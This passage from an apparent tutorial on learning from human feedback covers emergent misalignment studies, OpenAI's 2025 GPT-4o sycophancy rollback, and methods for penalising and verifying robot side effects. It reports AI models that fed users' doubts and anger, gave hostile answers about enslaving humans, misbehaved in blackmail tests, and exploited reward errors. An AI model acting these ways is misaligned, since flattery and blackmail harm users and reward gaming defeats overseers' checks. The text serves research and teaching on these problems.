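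When an agent has tools, a demonstration can include the missing step. For example, a transcript in which the agent looks up the parcel before naming a delivery day teaches it to check. If the demonstration contains only the final email, the agent may learn to write "Friday" without checking.

### Bad examples that spread

Demonstrations of one bad habit can change behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported it in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

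The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave none. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50 per cent.

In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching purposes, and training on the same code didn't produce the broad effect. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the intent an example implies as well as from the action. This matches the results with Claude, where the reasons behind an action changed what the model learned from it.

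Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect less common. They repeated the GPT-4o result, then trained 12 open models twice each on secure and insecure code and compared their answers on 240 prompts. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once.

The two groups also disagree about whether stopping training early would solve the problem. Betley and colleagues doubt it, because the coding skill of the one 32-billion-parameter model they tracked kept improving after the misalignment had begun. Schreiber and Goldstein looked at seven training runs that produced misalignment. In five of them, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. The other two kept 75 and 87 per cent. Early stopping therefore seems useful, though it sometimes loses more than a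 tenth of the skill, and developers can apply it only if they test behaviour unrelated to the training task during training.

Remedies for misalignment can also appear more effective than they are. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length largely explained this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three remedies reduced the behaviour, but it still reappeared in response to certain prompts, some of them harmless. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about the cause. Some attribute the misalignment to a "bad character" that the model had already learned from its original training text, and others to the intent the examples imply or to the training process.

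### Approval and flattery

Approval from users can teach an agent to please them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, encourage their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

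OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the company published no experiment that removed only the ratings. It is therefore uncertain how much of the problem the ratings caused.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI tried the update with a small number of users and got good results on ratings, preferences and usage. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no formal test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update based on the user results.

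A shop assistant who edits an email has to deal with the customer if the parcel is late, but someone who rates a flattering reply may not learn until much later, if ever, that the advice was bad.

### What developers report using

The 2026 reports describe training in several stages that relies heavily on examples written or rewritten by models. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic aligns Claude using documents and stories that reflect its constitution, demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

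Anthropic's researchers think the earlier Claude 4 models misbehaved in the blackmail tests largely because most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chat. Adding descriptions of tools to the chat exercises improved behaviour in the tests, even when the tools were no use for the request.

OpenAI says its alignment work on GPT-6 Astra ranged from the choice of pre-training data to the way it grades answers during reinforcement learning. The news site gentic.news reports that the company also tried small amounts of reinforcement learning on traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. The trained model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, including some on topics outside the training data.

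On-policy distillation has become a common final stage of training. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that use it to combine several specialised teachers in one model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve such teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. Solar Open 2's developers compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token, while Motif 3's developers use only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose.

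The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one teacher for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The type of task determines which teacher guides the student. This split makes it easier to train and test each teacher separately, but could recreate the gap that Anthropic found in Claude 4. If agentic tasks went only to the agentic teacher, the student would get no guidance from the safety teacher when it used tools.

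## Putting the lessons into the agent's behaviour and checking them

A robot that has learned a penalty for dirtying the rug still has to deliver the box. Its designers must decide how much extra time it may take to keep the rug clean, and then check that it behaves as the person wanted.

### Adding the penalty to the task score

The simplest method adds the two scores together. Anand and Saisubramanian give each action the score

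$$w_{\text{task}} \cdot r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{harm}} \cdot r_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ is the action's task reward, $r_{\text{harm}}$ is its learned penalty (a negative reward), and the weights $w$ set their relative importance. The researchers set both weights to 1.

On the earlier journey along the bottom edge of the rug, the direct route takes six moves and crosses four squares of rug, while the clean detour takes eight moves. With a penalty of 10 per square of rug, the direct route scores −46 and the detour −8, so the robot takes the detour. It would still take the detour if that route were 45 moves long, which an owner in a hurry may not want.

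The result also depends on the units, even when nobody's preferences change. If the designers score time in seconds and each move takes five seconds, the direct route scores −70, and the robot accepts a detour of at most 13 moves. Designers can adjust the weights to compensate, but they usually have to find good values by trial and error.

### Putting the task first, with some slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues instead give the task strict priority. The robot first finds the best possible score on the task. Among the policies that score within the slack of that best, it then chooses the one with the smallest penalty for side effects. The slack is in the same units as the task score, so an owner can allow "two extra moves" without working out how much dirt a move is worth.

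Their algorithm calculates the smallest slack that lets the robot avoid the side effect altogether:

1. Solve the task as usual and record the cost of the best policy.
2. Remove every action that causes the side effect.
3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions.
4. If there is a solution, the slack is the difference between the two costs. If there is none, the slack is infinite.

On the journey above, the costs are 6 and 8, so the slack is 2. If the rug stretched from wall to wall, the second search would find no route and the slack would be infinite. No amount of extra time would keep the rug clean, so a person has to set a limit on how much the robot may take. A person also has to set the limit when the calculated slack is more than they are willing to give up.

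For rooms without a clean route, the researchers set the slack at 15 per cent of the expected cost of the task, because the calculated slack in their other rooms was usually within that range. On the six-move journey this would allow 0.9 of a move, too little for the detour, so the figure isn't a general standard. When they gave the robot between 40 and 100 per cent of the calculated slack, damage tended to fall as the slack rose, and the cost of the task hardly changed.

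The robot will use all its slack even for a small reduction in the penalty. Suppose it needs a slack of half the task's cost to avoid all damage, while a slack of a quarter of the cost would leave a penalty of only 3. Given the larger slack, it takes the longer route, although many owners would accept the small penalty.

Designers should also check how their planner enforces the slack $\delta$. The published method allows an action only if it loses at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ compared with the best action in that state, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, as in the experiments, the direct route has a cost of 5.30 and the detour 6.73. The slack is therefore 1.43, but a single action may lose only 0.07. The detour's first move loses the whole 1.43, so the rule, applied literally, forbids the route the slack was meant to permit. Applying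 the limit to the cost of whole routes avoids this problem.

The algorithm also depends on correct labels. Demonstrations can lead the mismatch rule to penalise pushing the box over bare floor. If the robot removed every action with a learned penalty, it could not push the box, and the slack would be infinite even in a room with a clean route.

In the 2022 experiments, a weighted sum with a learned penalty did poorly no matter how much feedback the robot received. With a perfect model of the penalty, it sometimes did about as well as a fully informed robot, so errors in the learned penalty probably explain much of the poor result. The researchers had also adapted the weighted sum from a method designed for a different setting. Giving the task strict priority suits side effects that are unpleasant but tolerable, but the researchers note that avoiding harm would have to come first when people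 could be in danger.

### When the agent can't detect the rug

Neither method helps if the robot's state leaves out the cause of the damage, as when Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface type.

The invented room shows why. Of the 900 possible pushes, 80 put the box on the rug. If a strict teacher judges all 900, the average penalty for a push is 10 × 80/900, or about 0.89, and the robot applies that penalty to every push. The learned penalty is then 10.7 for the straight route across the room, which takes 12 pushes, and 16 for the 18-move detour. Teaching has therefore made the route over the rug look better, and further feedback would only make the estimate of 0.89 more precise.

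If the person approves "push right" in one place and rejects it in another, but the robot records the two situations as identical, the robot may be missing a feature that distinguishes them. People also contradict themselves, so it helps to ask again in the same place before concluding that a feature is missing.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to detect missing features automatically. The robot estimates $\beta$, the reliability of the person's choices, together with the feature weights. If no set of weights makes the person's behaviour look sensible, the estimate of $\beta$ is low for all of them, and the robot hardly changes its weights. In one example, a person pushed a robot arm to keep a cup upright, but the robot's model included only the distance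 to the table. The robot largely ignored the pushes when it estimated $\beta$, but with a fixed $\beta$ it wrongly changed the weight on that distance, and the arm's movement became unsteady.

This check can miss a gap when a known feature varies with the missing one. Twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's model didn't include distance from the person. In one arrangement, the robot correctly found that it couldn't explain their demonstrations. When the person was in a different position, some demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop, and from one of these the robot confidently inferred that the laptop mattered.

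Low confidence can also have other causes. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it at once. The robot should therefore treat low confidence as a reason to ask the person what they were trying to do.

Once the designers know what is missing, they can add a sensor or change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested changes to the room, such as putting a protective cover over the rug. In their box-pushing simulations, a program could use observations of at most five of the robot's runs to choose a change that prevented the damage without slowing the robot down. Feedback failed in the same test, partly because the robot's state left out information it needed.

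### Why fewer corrections can mislead

Corrections can become less frequent even when teaching has not worked, and the experiments in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* show why. A simulated car learned to follow paths through three homes, choosing at each step among 64 short movements. The teachers were programs with known preferences, such as avoiding stairs and chairs, and they corrected the car whenever its error exceeded 1.0.

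These are the teachers mentioned earlier who were too easily satisfied and so stopped correcting in two of the homes while the car's measured loss stayed near 20. The paper doesn't explain how a loss of 20 fits with a threshold of 1.0. The two numbers are presumably on different scales.

A second experiment supports the idea that the teachers were too lenient. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 1.0 in the home with stairs and chairs. Stricter teachers gave more corrections, and the final loss was lower. With the most lenient teachers, the car followed the path and ignored the stairs and chairs. The researchers suggest a threshold of about 0.25 to 0.5 as a compromise between good behaviour and the teacher's effort.

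Unlike a program, a human teacher gets tired and may let more mistakes pass as a session goes on. Corrections would then become rarer even if the robot had learned nothing. To check for this, someone who hasn't been teaching can review a random sample of the stretches that the teacher let pass. If they find no damage in 60 stretches, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one stretch in 20 contains any.

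A policy that has stopped changing is also weak evidence. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the last few demonstrations may simply have repeated the same information. Their robot instead estimates how badly it could still be doing:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{V^* - V^{\text{robot}}}{V^* - V^{\text{random}}}$$

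Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{robot}}$ is the value of the robot's policy, and $V^{\text{random}}$ is the value of moving at random. A regret of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than random. The robot doesn't know the true reward function, so it samples many that fit the demonstrations and calculates its regret under each. It stops asking once it is confident that its regret is below the person's limit under at least 95 per cent of the possible reward functions. With 59 independent samples, it can use the largest regret among them as the bound, because the chance that all 59 fall below the 95th percentile is about 5 per cent.

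In simulations, this rule was much better than waiting for the policy to settle at determining when the robot had learned enough. Trinh and colleagues also tested it with 11 people. With the rule, the robot needed demonstrations in 22 per cent of the states in a gridworld, compared with 45 per cent when it waited for its policy to settle. People rated the resulting behaviour higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

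The bound covers only reward functions the robot can represent. If the rug isn't among the robot's features, none of the sampled reward functions penalises dirtying it, and the robot can calculate a low regret with high confidence even though it dirties the rug on every run.

### Tests in new and tempting situations

A better test puts the robot in rooms it hasn't seen, with the rug, the start and the goal in different places. The test also needs a suitable measure. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) compares a robot's path in new simulated environments with a person's using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. This works well when the aim is to follow the person's route, but it can be misleading when the aim is to avoid side effects. Suppose the person goes round the top of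 the rug along row 5. A robot that takes row 6 stays within one square of the person's path but dirties four squares of rug. A robot that goes round the bottom keeps the rug clean but strays up to six squares from the person's path.

The rooms should also be ones where the robot would dirty the rug without training. Running the untrained robot in them shows which ones qualify. If it dirties the rug in only 5 of 20 rooms, the trained robot's clean record in the other 15 is no evidence that teaching worked. The rooms where the untrained robot dirties the rug should include short and long detours, because a robot may protect the rug when that takes two extra moves but not when it takes six. A few rooms should contain something harmless, such as a doormat, to show whether the robot has become too cautious.

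*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) warns that a robot may do the right thing for the wrong reasons. A robot that stays off a rug in the middle of the room may have learned to avoid the middle of the room rather than the rug itself. Moving only the rug to the edge of the room would show which it had learned.

Designers should report task performance and damage together, because a robot can avoid damage by never moving, or finish faster while causing more damage. In Anand and Saisubramanian's navigation task, a robot using Ghosal and colleagues' method had an average task cost of 40.1, compared with 51.4 for a robot that knew the true penalties. The first robot was faster because it had not fully learned the penalties, and it caused more damage.

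### Questioning the robot about its reward

Test runs can cover only some situations. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a short examination, like a driving test, that asks the robot which of two trajectories it prefers. They call a policy $\pi$ aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, in every state $s$,

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \epsilon$$

where $V_R$ measures value by the person's own reward function $R$.

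Some questions test the robot's penalty more strictly than others. Suppose the owner would make up to four extra moves to protect each square of rug. The robot prefers the eight-move detour to the six-move route over four squares if its penalty exceeds 0.5 moves per square. It prefers the 18-move detour to the 12-move route only if its penalty exceeds 1.5. A robot with a penalty of 1 therefore answers the first question correctly and the second incorrectly. Asking the second question makes the first unnecessary, provided the robot also prefers the shorter of two clean routes.

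Brown and colleagues find such questions by listing every inequality that ranks a right action above a wrong one, then discarding those that the others imply. In a small world with a goal, land and water, only two questions remained. The first checked that the robot would rather reach the goal than cross more land, and the second that it would rather cross land than water. Correct answers prove that the robot is aligned in that environment, as long as it always acts on its reward function and its reward uses the same features as the person's.

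If the robot can answer only "What would you do here?", the test can't prove alignment, because the robot might act differently next time. The test can still catch mistakes. In the experiments, asking about every state along a few informative trajectories was almost perfectly accurate. It also took fewer questions than asking in states where the wrong action is especially bad, which produced many redundant questions.

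Most people can't write down their own reward function, so the researchers also built tests from answers to comparison questions. In a driving simulation with artificial answers, one test classified every reward function correctly using six questions chosen from 100. In a pilot study with real people's answers, accuracy was 72 per cent. A test with that accuracy can help screen robots but shouldn't be the only basis for deciding whether to use one.

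Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments are enough to verify alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester has to know their own reward function, be able to build any environment and see the robot's whole policy. Someone teaching a robot in their own living room can't meet these requirements.

### Checking the reward where the planner uses it

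A learned reward can pass a test on ordinary examples and still produce bad behaviour, because a planner searches for high scores and may find behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, trained a reward model on one person's comparisons of a simulated arm opening a drawer. The model agreed with 97 per cent of the comparisons held back for testing. A policy copied from demonstrations opened the drawer in all ten runs. When a planner searched hard for higher-scoring variations on that policy, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. In recorded examples, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

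The researchers trace much of this to the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the person couldn't tell apart. The planner needed the order of such close pairs, but the test counted only pairs the person could decide.

Their remedy is to test the model on behaviour that the planner itself proposes. Someone ranks 100 pairs of these proposals, and the designers count the share $c$ that the model orders the same way. They then estimate the correlation between learned and true scores as

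$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

If the model agrees with half the rankings, the estimate is 0 and the planner shouldn't search. If it agrees with three quarters, the estimate is 0.71 and some search is reasonable. When the researchers ranked the pairs by the true reward and limited the search this way, the arm opened the drawer in every run.

Someone other than the teacher should rank the pairs. When the person who had trained the model also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With a second person's rankings, it opened in all ten. Bakshi and Bose explain that this check can't reveal a mistake that the model and the evaluator share. They also found it helped to use half of a fixed number of labels on the planner's own behaviour.

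### From symptom to next feedback

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to collect next |
|---|---|---|
| The person gives different verdicts in situations the robot records as identical | The state lacks a feature | The person's reason; after adding the feature, approval in both situations |
| Corrections stop but damage continues | The teacher is too lenient, tired or not watching | A second person's approval of randomly chosen uncorrected actions |
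| The robot protects the rug only in the room where it learned | It learned about a location or a nearby object | Corrections in a room with the rug somewhere else |
| It takes long detours around harmless things | False penalties from corrections or demonstrations | Approval of the actions it avoids |
| It protects the rug only when the detour is short | The penalty or the slack is too small | Comparisons between dirt and extra moves, or a new limit from the owner |
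| It chooses the worse of two unavoidable harms | The labels don't record severity | Severity ratings or comparisons of the two harms |
| A copied policy fails after one slip | The demonstrations contain no recoveries | Corrections during the robot's own runs |
| The learned reward passes its test but the behaviour is poor | The planner exploits errors in the reward | Comparisons of the planner's own proposals, with a second person to check them |
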